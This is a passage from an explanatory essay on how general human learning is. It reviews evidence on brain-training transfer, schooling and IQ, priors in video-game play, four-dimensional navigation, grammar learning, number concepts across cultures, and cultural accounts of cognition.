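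A likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of control group. People who know they are getting brain training may try harder on the final test, so comparing them with people who did nothing isn't enough. An active control group does another demanding task that seems just as likely to help. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that repeatedly found medium to large benefits from training older adults, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. When another study compared the same training with a difficult visual search task, the benefits for similar tasks were small and far transfer disappeared.

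The table shows Gobet and Sala's estimates of far transfer, in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, 0.1 would be 1.5 points.

| Training | All studies, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | Samples with active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 | 27 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 | 16 |
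| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 | 17 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 | 34 |

(The children in the table had no learning disabilities, but the result for working memory training was about the same in children who did.)

Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer doesn't exist. For working memory and music this is hard to dispute, but three samples are too few to conclude much about chess. An average effect of zero could hide benefits for some people, but only if training made others worse, which seems unlikely. Gobet and Sala did find near transfer, even with good control groups.

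Not everyone accepts this reading. Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups, although Gobet and Sala object that Au and colleagues counted some studies more than once. *Training Willpower* reviews 16 meta-analyses of executive function training, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, because that review counts memory training as producing far transfer if it improves another executive function, such as suppressing an automatic response.

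Even near transfer may be unreliable in some groups. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a meta-analysis of trials with people who had mild cognitive impairment, estimated near transfer immediately after training at 0.14 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from −0.23 to 0.50, so the training may have produced no near transfer.

### Why does school seem to work better?

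School appears to raise intelligence scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 615,812 people and found gains of about one to five IQ points for each extra year of education. Because people with higher scores also tend to stay in education longer, the analysis included only studies designed to separate cause from effect.

The largest gain, 5.23 points, came from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling. Reforms that made people stay in school longer raised scores by an average of 2.06 points. Norway, for example, extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different places. Men who had the longer schooling scored about 3.7 points higher per extra year on the army's test at 19.

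Studies that followed people over time and adjusted for an earlier test gave the smallest gain, 1.20 points, and even that may be too high because test scores are noisy. Suppose that people who go to university have an average ability of 110, that those who don't have an average of 90, and that a fifth of the variation in each group's test scores is noise. If one person from each group scored 100 on the early test, the best estimate of true ability is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102 for the one who goes to university and 98 for the other. On a later, perfectly accurate test, the one who went to university should score four points higher on average, even if university did nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the estimated benefit of higher education shrinks after correcting for this measurement error.

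The evidence for earlier schooling is much stronger, but it doesn't show that school improves the general machinery. Nearly half of the estimates based on cut-off dates used tests of things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. Direct teaching can't explain all the gains, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found them in every broad category of ability, and they lasted into old age. However, *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school could improve even reasoning and memory scores by teaching useful strategies and test-taking skills.

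If schooling raised g, the gains should be largest on the tests that depend most on g. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined this in 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at 70. People with more education tended to score higher at 70 than their early test predicted, but the pattern fitted improvements in particular skills better than an increase in g. One study can't rule out a general effect, especially since nobody assigned these people to more or less education.

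### How one learner ends up with many narrow skills

Training experiments test whether practice can improve general machinery, which is different from whether people have any. The failure of far transfer is what we would expect if the mind were made of separate devices, since exercising one wouldn't improve the others, but also if it were a general learner whose capacity is fixed. DreamCoder's general learning procedure, for example, didn't improve when the system learned to sort lists.

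Chess players seem to gain mostly knowledge of chess from practice. William Chase and Herbert Simon reported in 1973 that a master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could remember far more of it than a beginner, but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions. If chess had improved the master's memory in general, the arrangement should have mattered much less.

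A better test of general machinery is whether the same people learn quickly in unrelated subjects. Deary and colleagues report that intelligence scores are among the best predictors of how well people learn a job, and that the correlations are moderate across all kinds of work. Prior knowledge could explain part of this, but we would expect the same pattern if people use some of the same learning processes whatever they are learning.

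Thorndike and Woodworth's shared elements can also explain why schooling carries over more widely than chess. If a new task requires ten things and you already know six of them from an earlier task, you have only four left to learn, even if you learn no faster than before. Reading and arithmetic are part of a great many tasks, whereas chess openings are useful only in chess. Shared elements aren't always enough, though. Most of the students who tried to solve the tumour problem needed a hint to use the fortress story, even though they already knew it.

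A chess master who takes up programming will therefore start as a beginner, even if both skills rely heavily on the same frontal and parietal regions. The master may well learn faster than most people, but probably would have done so without learning chess.

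## How much does human learning rely on expectations about the world?

Even complete beginners start with many expectations, such as that things that look alike will behave alike. Researchers can test how much people depend on these expectations by giving them a task in which they no longer hold.

### Taking the familiar cues out of a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, while climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, but didn't explain the goal. People still finished in 1.8 minutes on average.

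The researchers then made altered versions with the same layout and goal, and gave each one to 120 new people. Two of the versions build on another altered version, so the last column shows how much longer each version took than the one it was based on.

| Version of the game | Average minutes | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | – |
| Whole screen turned on its side, or arrow keys reversed | about 3 | about 1.2 |
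| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Textures fill the empty space, so players can't see where to walk or climb | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Textures as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 2.9 |
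| Plain blocks as above, plus decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 18.2 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that distinct objects are worth investigating, followed by the expectation that similar things behave alike. They rank knowledge of what particular objects mean, and of where one can walk or climb, lower. But their ranking uses the total time players took on each version of the game, and the two slowest versions before the last each hide two cues. Ranked by the extra time that hiding each cue added, objects still come first, with the other visual cues close behind.

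Hiding each of the four visual cues separately added delays that, together with the original 1.8 minutes, total 13.5 minutes. Players took 20 minutes when all four were hidden at once, and even that is probably too low, because many gave up. This suggests that players can use the other cues when one is missing. A player who can't recognise a spike can still learn that red blocks are deadly, but not if red blocks also stop behaving alike.

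To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to a program that learns by trial and error. The program needed about 4 million actions, compared with about 3,000 for people, but it did no worse when the researchers hid the meaning of objects, their locations, or where one could walk. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because its type of neural network is built to treat similar patterns as meaning similar things, so the program was relying on a prior too.

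Many people who played the version with no cues said they could finish it only by memorising it. This was sensible because an object's appearance no longer indicated how it behaved. The 20 minutes they took show how much the cues had helped, but not that people are bad at forming new concepts, since the screen offered hardly any to form.

People with wrong expectations can do worse than people with none. Players took longer to finish a game when its objects were drawn as misleading pictures than when they were plain blocks. In another game, which showed a robot and a princess, 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

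### Using space to think about colour and sound

People can also apply expectations from one domain to another. In a series of online experiments, volunteers learned to identify three kinds of alien by their signals. Each signal was a sequence of four items from a 4 × 4 grid. For some people, the items were stars that appeared at different positions in a grid on the screen. For others, the items were shapes that varied in two features, such as colour and spikiness, with four levels of each. A third group heard sounds that varied in two ways.

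Each alien was identified by its pattern of moves through the grid, such as north-east, west, south-east. After 120 practice trials, the researchers rotated the patterns. A quarter turn changes that example to north-west, south, north-east. Excluding people who answered more or less at random, 35 of the 41 in the star group treated a rotated pattern as the same alien, compared with none of the 38 in the shape group and none of the 26 in the sound group. People in the shape and sound groups had learned to follow a single feature, for example by noticing that the shapes went spiky, smooth, spiky, smooth.

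New groups first learned which screen position went with each shape or sound, and practised the patterns with stars. The next day, 36 of 40 people given shapes and 29 of 37 given sounds recognised rotated patterns, again excluding those who answered at random. Most could also do this with a new pair of features, such as transparency and squareness. People who had instead learned to match sounds with shapes got no such benefit. About 65% of them matched well enough to show they were attending to both features, so attention alone doesn't explain the difference.

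These results support the idea that people use space as a scaffold for more abstract concepts, much as Dehaene suggested for mathematics. But they don't show which brain areas are involved, and people needed 288 matching trials to build the scaffold, so this was hardly learning on demand.

It's also debatable whether the people who failed to recognise rotated patterns were making a mistake. A teapot turned on its side is still a teapot, and its up and down have become left and right. Nothing in ordinary life turns colour into spikiness in the same way. The single-feature rule also fitted everything that the first shape and sound groups had seen during practice. Their expectations suited the world well, but the experimenters had chosen a concept that people have little reason to expect in ordinary life.

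### Finding the way in four dimensions

Nobody has lived in four-dimensional space, so learning to navigate it is a good test of whether people can go beyond what evolution and experience prepared them for. Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, had five adults practise on computer mazes at home. Each four-dimensional maze was a corridor with three bends, one to the left or right, one up or down, and one in a direction the researchers called "hot" or "cold". Colours helped to indicate this extra direction, but it worked like the others, and players could turn until a "hot" corridor lay straight ahead.

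At the end of the corridor, players had to point back to the start, which they could no longer see, and the program then showed them their error in degrees. Random pointing gives an average error of 90°. A player who understood only three dimensions could still do much better by ignoring one of the four stretches of corridor. If all four stretches have length 1 and run at right angles to each other, the start is √4 = 2 units away. The player points as if only the other three stretches existed, which would put the start √3 units away, so the error is the angle whose cosine is √3/2, or 30°. The real stretches varied in length, and a simulated player with perfect three-dimensional skills had an average error of 28°.

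Four of the five people clearly beat this benchmark, with average errors of 8° to 17° in their last ten mazes. They needed between 52 and 194 mazes, which took roughly one and a half to five and a half hours. The fifth stopped after 164 mazes with an error still at 28°. The other four had also spent some time at a level that three-dimensional reasoning could explain before they improved again, so it is unclear whether the fifth would have improved with more practice.

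Other researchers have found similar differences between people. In earlier maze experiments at UC Irvine, everyone improved, but only two people showed they could handle every kind of four-dimensional rotation.

Simpler judgments take less practice. People with basic knowledge of geometry have managed to judge lengths and angles in four-dimensional figures with little exposure and no feedback. They apparently used mental images, which were primitive and didn't last. Recognising whole objects seems harder. In a small pilot experiment for a master's thesis, *The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, people were close to chance at telling four-dimensional shapes from their mirror images when they got no feedback. They did better with feedback, and were almost perfect with a single shape they had got to know.

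Whether anyone sees in four dimensions is less clear. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (2023), people wearing virtual-reality headsets judged whether a cube, or its four-dimensional equivalent, was keeping its shape as it moved. When they could move their heads, all five people were right about 90% of the time or more. Their accuracy didn't differ reliably between the two kinds of object, though with only five people the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The time they took did differ reliably. The researchers call the ability "3 1/2 D perception" because they have no evidence that anyone fully experienced the fourth dimension.

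Aflalo and Graziano suggest that the brain handles space with general rules for distances and rotations, which people can extend with practice, rather than with a fixed three-dimensional map. Five people are too few to show how common this ability is, but even one success shows that human spatial abilities can extend beyond three dimensions.

### A grammar that counts words

Some linguists think people are born with expectations about grammar, known as universal grammar, which rule out certain languages. No known human language has a rule that depends on counting words, for example, even though such a rule would be easy to state.

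Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993) tested this in *Learning the impossible* with an invented language called Epun. Their main participant was Christopher, a 31-year-old man who could translate from about 16 languages but couldn't look after himself and scored far below average on non-verbal intelligence tests. They thought he had an intact or even enhanced language module and impaired general reasoning. If so, he should learn ordinary languages easily but have trouble with "impossible" rules, which other people could solve like puzzles. They compared him with four linguistics students.

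Epun has no word for "not". To make a sentence negative, you put the verb before the subject. The students made no mistakes with this, and Christopher gradually got better at it. In the past tense, the object comes first. Three of the four students mastered this rule, but in two sets of exercises Christopher got it wrong in every relevant sentence he translated into Epun.

The third rule was for emphasis. To say that the man *did* go yesterday, you add "-nog" to the third word of the sentence, whatever that word is. Neither Christopher nor any of the students worked this out. The students said they had tried many hypotheses about which types of word "-nog" attached to. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who knew less about linguistics might have done better, because they would have been more willing to try counting words.

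The students' failure doesn't fit the original prediction very well, because general reasoning should have led them to the rule. You can understand the rule from a single sentence of explanation, and the students presumably could have too, so their failure doesn't show that it is unlearnable. Their expectations kept them from considering the right hypothesis, much as the people who knew the fortress story didn't think to apply it to the tumour.

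To look for signs of two kinds of learning in the brain, Musso, Moro and colleagues taught German speakers real rules from Italian or Japanese, along with "unreal" rules that broke universal grammar, such as rules based on a word's position (*Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, 2003). The participants learned both kinds of rule, but activity in Broca's area, a region important for grammar, increased only as they learned the real ones. They seem to have learned the unreal rules in a different way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences therefore overstates the result in *Artificial grammar learning*, where it summarises the experiment as showing that people can't learn languages that break the principles of natural grammar.

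None of this proves that the expectations are inborn. In *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind* (1997), the psychologist Elizabeth Bates points out that Christopher had a mental age of at least five on his worst tests, whereas most children learn the bulk of their grammar by three. He therefore had enough general ability to learn a language without a special module. She also notes that people in every culture eat with their hands, but nobody thinks this requires an inborn hand-feeding module, because hands, mouths and food are enough to explain it. The limits of memory and attention might similarly explain universal features of grammar. Adults also have good reason not to expect a counting rule after decades of using languages without one.

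### Childhood theories under time pressure

Learning a better theory doesn't seem to remove the old one. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to people's naïve theories of nature after they learn scientific ones. In an experiment they published in 2012, they measured how quickly and accurately 150 college students judged 200 scientific statements, according to Scientific American. Half of the statements agreed with both science and early intuitions, or with neither. The other half agreed with only one of the two.

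In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young found that students were slower and less accurate at judging statements when science and intuition disagreed. Students had more trouble with "bubbles have weight" than with "bricks have weight", and took longer to confirm that the earth goes round the sun than that the moon goes round the earth. Familiarity could explain some of the difference, because people have more experience with the weight of bricks. But the effect appears in ten subjects, from fractions to germs, and Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington found that early theories persist even in people with an average age of 65, more than four decades after they learned the scientific ones.

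Intuitive physics can also affect memory. When people try to remember where a moving object vanished, they tend to place it too far along its path. According to Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?*, the path they imagine fits Newton's laws less well than the old theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries a push that gradually wears off.

Brain scans may show people holding back their first answer. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites studies in which areas linked to inhibition became more active when people reasoned about counterintuitive science. But frontal areas respond to many kinds of difficulty, so some of the extra activity could be due to harder questions.

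Occidental College's *science fact or fiction* reports Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge masks early intuitions rather than replacing them. This counts against the view that learning a new concept simply overwrites the old one, but much less against the claim that people can learn new concepts. A student who needs an extra moment to say that bubbles have weight has still learned that they do. Keeping the old theory may even be useful, because someone deciding where to put a garden bench is better off thinking of the sun as moving across the sky.

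### Quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics, the gap between knowledge and intuition is much wider. Suppose a particle can reach a spot through either of two slits. Physicists give each route a number called an amplitude, add the amplitudes, and square the result to get the probability that the particle arrives there. If the amplitudes are 1/2 and −1/2, opening either slit alone gives a probability of (1/2)² = 1/4. Opening both gives (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0, so the particle can no longer reach that spot. By contrast, if you threw snowballs at a wall through a gap in a fence, making a second gap would never stop them from reaching a spot they could hit before.

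Anyone who can add and square numbers can follow this calculation, and physicists use more advanced versions to make extremely accurate predictions. Yet Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum theory, said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Physicists can calculate what will happen, but they still disagree about what the theory implies about the world, and most people never come to find its results obvious.

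Physicists clearly have the right abstractions, because their predictions are so accurate. Quantum mechanics therefore supports the claim that people can learn such unfamiliar abstractions, but not that they can do so quickly, since it took many physicists decades to develop and still takes students years to learn. The lack of intuition may also be partly due to the kind of practice people get. The people in the mazes turned corners, saw the view change, and found out straight away how well they had pointed. Physics students mostly solve equations, and can't explore an atom in this way. But this is speculation, and possibly no amount of practice would make quantum mechanics feel natural.

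### Are expectations walls or a head start?

This evidence could mean that people can learn only what their expectations allow, or that expectations make learning faster but people can still learn without their help.

The second reading fits better. Most of the maze players got past three dimensions, the German speakers learned rules that no human language has, and physicists learned to use amplitudes. If expectations were fixed limits on what people can learn, more practice or a good explanation shouldn't have helped in these cases.

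But learning without helpful expectations can be so slow that it is nearly as bad as being unable to learn. Hiding the visual cues in a small video game made it take 11 times as long, and a bigger game would have had far more possibilities to try. The linguistics students needed only one hint to learn the rule for "-nog", but without it they might have gone on testing sensible hypotheses for years. Expectations therefore limit what people can discover by themselves much more than what they can learn from someone who knows the answer. We also can't judge how general human learning is by how quickly people learn in ordinary life, because their expectations there are usually right.

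Dubey and colleagues note that babies as young as two months already expect objects to move as connected wholes, but don't become good at recognising particular objects until about 18 to 24 months. In their view, players depend more on priors that appear earlier in development, though this pattern is weaker when dependence is measured by extra playing time. Many psychologists count the early expectation about objects as core knowledge, but two-month-olds have already had some time to learn it.

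Even a prior that everyone shares could be learned. Bates gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. Neural networks with no prior knowledge develop similar units when trained on a related vision problem, which suggests that learning to solve such problems tends to produce them. If the same is true of expecting the world to contain objects, or expecting similar things to behave alike, other kinds of learners should acquire these priors too, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

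Other priors in the game must have come from experience. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, yet nearly all players of the original game went for the key first. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 out of 120 reached the key before the door. The rest couldn't use knowledge they had only because other people make keys and doors and draw them in ways everyone recognises, though they were no worse at learning.

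## How much of the ability comes from language, schooling and culture?

People learn about keys from other people, and they may learn about the number seven the same way. Seven looks like a strong candidate for a natural abstraction, because seven wolves and seven stones have something in common whoever is looking at them, and anyone who keeps track of it can predict that seven guests will need seven spoons. Yet some adults don't seem to have this abstraction, which you wouldn't expect if people formed natural abstractions by themselves once they attended to the right things.

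### How children learn to count

Children can usually recite the first few number words at 2 to 2½, but they don't yet know what the words mean. In the early 1990s the psychologist Karen Wynn tested this by asking children to hand over one fish, then two, then three. *On the relation between grammatical number and cardinal numbers in development*, a review that describes her findings, calls the youngest children "pre-number knowers", who may give a handful whatever the number. "One-knowers" give one fish when asked for one, and two or more when asked for any other number. Children then become "two-knowers", and later "three-knowers".

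Children take 6 to 12 months to go from reciting the count list to learning the meanings of the first four number words, according to *No intrinsic gender differences in children’s earliest numerical abilities*. At around 3½, they seem to grasp quite suddenly that counting a set tells them how many things are in it, and that this works for all the number words they know. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that Tsimane' children in the Bolivian Amazon go through the same stages at different ages.

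This is very slow compared with learning a new character from one example, even though the children often hear the words and adults point at things while saying the words.

### Carey's bootstrapping account

Susan Carey thinks the learning is slow because children have to build a new way of representing number. Carey (2004) calls the process bootstrapping, and says it creates representations more powerful than those the learner had at the start. For counting, it works roughly like this:

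1. The child memorises the number words in order. They are placeholders at first, like the words of a nursery rhyme.
2. She learns "one", "two" and "three" separately, by linking each word to a mental model of a set of that size. She can do this because infants already keep track of about three objects at once.
3. She notices that when she counts a small set, the last word she says is also the word for the whole set.
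4. She notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set.
5. She concludes that this holds for the rest of the list. "Seven" now means one more than six, though she has no mental model of seven separate things.

If this is right, learning can increase what a mind can express, which Fodor denied. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), Carey argues that children's thinking develops through episodes of qualitative change like this one.

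Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) object that the last step is circular. They imagine twins who can both recite the words up to "nine", know what the first three mean, and draw the conclusion in step 5. One twin goes on to use ordinary numbers. The other's number words start again after "nine", like the hours on a clock, so she uses the same word for two objects and for twelve. Everything the twins have learned fits both systems. To rule out the second, a child would already have to know that each number is followed by a new one and that the series never loops back, which is a large part of what she is supposed to be learning.

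This is partly the same problem as the daxes, and any learner needs a prior to solve it. A child who knows that "two" means exactly two also has a good reason to reject a system in which it means twelve as well. But in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008) still doubt that infants' abilities with quantities lead to mathematics in the way most researchers assume.

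Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, concedes in reply that simple counting represents only a finite part of the natural numbers, and that children need several episodes of bootstrapping to get the rest. Step 5 may achieve even less than Carey claims, because Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found in 2012 that many children who can count out a set correctly don't yet know that adding one object to it moves you to the next number word. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, also doubts Carey's account, and looks for other ways language and symbols could help children learn about number.

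### Adults without number words

The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, asked seven of them to match sets of objects by laying out the same number of batteries, though most of his data came from four men. When they only had to match one line of batteries with another, they were right about 75% of the time even with the largest sets. In harder versions, such as matching a line that ran at right angles to their own, accuracy fell to zero for the largest sets.

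Their answers were still right on average, so they weren't guessing. The spread was about 15% of the number shown, similar to that of college students who have to estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone with that spread will get four exactly right about 60% of the time, but eight only about a third of the time. Gordon concluded that this was a rare case in which a language prevents its speakers from having a concept.

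Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the tests with 14 adults, using spools of thread and balloons.

| What participants had to match | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| An evenly spaced line of spools in front of them | 54 of 56 |
| A line of spools in uneven clusters | 50 of 56 |
| A line of spools pointing away from them | 24 of 56 |
| A line of spools that the experimenter then hid | 24 of 56 |
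| Spools dropped one at a time into a cup | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã could match a quantity they had no word for almost perfectly when it was laid out in front of them, but they had trouble when they had to keep track of it across space or time. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a "cognitive technology" for remembering quantities. They suspect that the batteries in Gordon's experiment had rolled about on an uneven surface. They add that you can pass the easiest test by putting one balloon next to each spool, without thinking of the total. The Pirahã clearly understood that one more or one less would be wrong, but this doesn't show that they had the concept SEVEN.

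Even the result for spools in plain view is disputed. In a later retest, Pirahã speakers couldn't reliably match more than three objects they could see. The villagers Frank and colleagues tested may have had some earlier number lessons, which could explain the difference. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares the three studies, argues that language helps people recognise exact quantities above three.

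People who do know number words have similar trouble when they can't use them. The American Scholar's *A Language Without Exact Numbers* describes an experiment in which Bostonians who were kept from counting failed much as the Pirahã had. This supports the idea that number words are a tool people use in the moment and don't permanently change how people see quantities.

### A few words are not enough

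The Mundurukú, also in Brazil, have words for one to five but don't count with them. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 Mundurukú speakers and 10 French people. When shown five dots, the Mundurukú used their word for five only 28% of the time, and they also used it for six to nine dots.

The Mundurukú could still judge which of two sets of 20 to 80 dots was larger, and could estimate the sum of two large sets as well as the French did. But they struggled with exact subtraction. In one task, they saw some dots go into a can and some come out, then chose whether none, one or two were left. When there were eight dots at the start, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Pica and colleagues suggest that the Mundurukú struggled because they lacked a counting routine, since having a word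 for five hadn't made them use it exactly.

Both groups differ from Europeans in many ways besides language, so they may care less about exact numbers. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by comparing people within one culture. The Tsimane' language has a full set of number words, but some adults know only the first twenty or so. In a matching task, 30 adults switched from exact answers to estimates, always at or below the highest number they could count to. Pitt and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact numbers possible. It is good evidence, but the study didn't assign people to learn more or fewer number words, so adults who deal with exact quantities more often could have learned to count further for that reason.

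Formal schooling seems to matter less than having a way to count. The Awetý of Brazil have exactly twenty number expressions, which refer to fingers and toes. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 speakers with limited and uneven teaching in mathematics. Their average scores on the non-verbal tasks with numbers up to twenty ranged from 87.5% to 97%, and the study found no reliable difference between them and Brazilians who had been to ordinary schools. With only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference.

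There is also evidence that people can do some number tasks without number words. Indigenous Australian children whose languages have no words for larger exact numbers did as well on some tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Indigenous children used the positions of the objects, a strategy the Melbourne children rarely tried. This strategy presumably becomes impractical with large numbers.

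### Living among people who count

The strongest test of learning on demand comes from deaf adults in Nicaragua who can't hear Spanish, have never learned a sign language, and communicate with their own gestures, called homesigns. They have jobs and use money, so they have good reason to pay attention to exact numbers, and the people around them count all the time.

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four homesigners. They recognised banknotes and could compare their values. They also knew that every set has an exact size. An experimenter put objects in a box, held up fingers to show how many there were, and then either changed the number or just stirred the box. The homesigners gave the same gesture 97% of the time when the number stayed the same, and never when it changed.

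But the homesigners couldn't work out exact numbers reliably. One described ten sheep by holding up nine fingers. On six matching tasks, they were right 93% of the time with sets of up to three and 33% of the time with larger sets. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school got 91% of the larger sets right, and two deaf users of American Sign Language got 94%, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the result. Even when the objects stayed in view, the homesigners matched only 61% of the larger sets. They could have put one chip next to each of the experimenter's chips, but they used their fingers instead.

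These adults had motive, attention and decades of examples, and still hadn't invented counting, which seems to conflict with the idea that attention and a few examples are enough. However, there were only four of them, and they had missed out on all of language, so a lack of number words may not explain the result. *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, with 30 deaf participants, also found that living among people who use numbers isn't enough. But a Columbia University page about the project reports that some adults who couldn't recite a list of numbers could still judge large sets exactly in certain situations.

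### White bears and firewood

Reasoning may depend on culture too. In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, where a literacy campaign had reached some people but not others. He told them that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked what colour the bears there were. Many who had never been to school wouldn't conclude that they were white. One said he had only ever seen a black bear, and that each place has its own animals.

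Luria also showed people a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and asked which one didn't belong. The expected answer is the log, because the others are tools. Unschooled villagers often said that all four belonged together, because a saw and a hatchet are no use without wood. Luria told one man that somebody else had left out the log, and the man replied that this person probably had plenty of firewood. People with only a year or two of schooling usually gave the expected answers.

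Luria thought schooling and new ways of working had changed how people think. School does raise intelligence scores, but a year or two adds only a few points, which seems too little to explain such a change. Perhaps school mainly teaches people how to treat a certain kind of question. Pupils get used to answering from the information in the problem, even when it is about places they have never seen and the teacher already knows the answer. Outside school, it would be odd to ask a stranger about bears he has never seen, and he would be sensible to say he doesn't know.

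Two later studies support this explanation. In the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, who teach their own script outside school. People who had been to school were better at explaining their answers to logic problems, but people who could read only the Vai script had no such advantage. In 2005, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that unschooled Brazilian adults reasoned from unfamiliar premises much more readily if the experimenter said the story was set on another planet. Like the students who knew the fortress story, these adults could already draw the inference but needed a hint about when to do it. Luria's villagers could also classify things, but they sorted by use, which is arguably the more helpful way to sort tools and wood.

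### The case for culture first

Some researchers go further and argue that culture produces much of this generality. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes compares abilities such as imitation and understanding other minds to reading, for which people develop specialised machinery only by being taught. Heyes thinks people also develop many other distinctively human abilities by learning them from others. On this view, babies inherit a strong general ability to form associations and a tendency to pay attention to people.

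The anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasises how little people can work out alone. One of his examples in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861, in a place where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a plant that Aboriginal people also ate, but apparently didn't know how to prepare it safely and didn't work it out, even though they had the plant and badly needed to.

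*How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) gives language the leading role. It describes a vocabulary as thousands of abstractions that earlier people discovered and that are "much easier to learn than to reinvent". Words also seem to help people attend to one feature at a time. People learn categories more easily when they can name the parts that matter, and have more trouble learning rules when something interferes with their use of language. After a stroke that damages language, some people find it hard to see that cherries and bricks have a similar colour.

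This seems to conflict with the brain scans in which reasoning, mathematics and code hardly engaged the language areas. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded from such evidence that language is mainly for communication. Lupyan and colleagues answer that an ability can depend on language while it develops and then run without it. Understanding other people's beliefs may be an example, since adults who lose language to a stroke largely keep this ability, but deaf people who grow up without a language have trouble with it. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* found this trouble among Nicaraguan homesigners, who have watched other people act on their beliefs all their lives. The answer from Lupyan and colleagues explains both sets of findings, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because scans of adults can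 no longer count against it.

Kroupin, Davis and Henrich (2025), in *Beyond Newton*, criticise psychologists for assuming that their findings hold for all humans. They want researchers to state in which environments an ability should appear. This is a serious problem for the evidence on fast concept learning, because much of it comes from students. Students have had at least twelve years of school and are used to strangers showing them shapes and asking for the rule. We don't know how much of their speed comes from that experience.

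### Does culture only supply the content?

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with general learning machinery. People everywhere seem able to acquire these tools when someone teaches them, so culture may supply the content and direct people's attention while the machinery stays the same. Luria's pupils needed only a year or two. Most Pano languages in the Amazon had settled words only for "one" and "two", but speakers have borrowed Spanish numerals and made up new expressions as trade has become more important (*Making up numbers in Pano languages*). Heyes's theory even requires general machinery, since babies need some way to learn their first gadget.

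But teaching doesn't always work quickly. The linguist Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that he and his family held evening classes for Pirahã adults, who wanted to know whether traders were cheating them. After eight months, nobody could count to ten. Macmillan's *Can You Count Without Number Words?* gives Gibson's view that the Pirahã can learn to count but have no use for numbers. That doesn't fit well with adults asking for lessons, though it could be true of daily life. Perhaps they started too late, or the lessons were poor. We can't assume that a willing adult with a teacher will learn every simple abstraction quickly.

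The reply also leaves out how long the content took to appear. Carey notes that the concept of number once included only positive whole numbers, and that zero, fractions and negative numbers came later. People had been writing numbers for more than three thousand years before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta set out rules for calculating with zero in 628.

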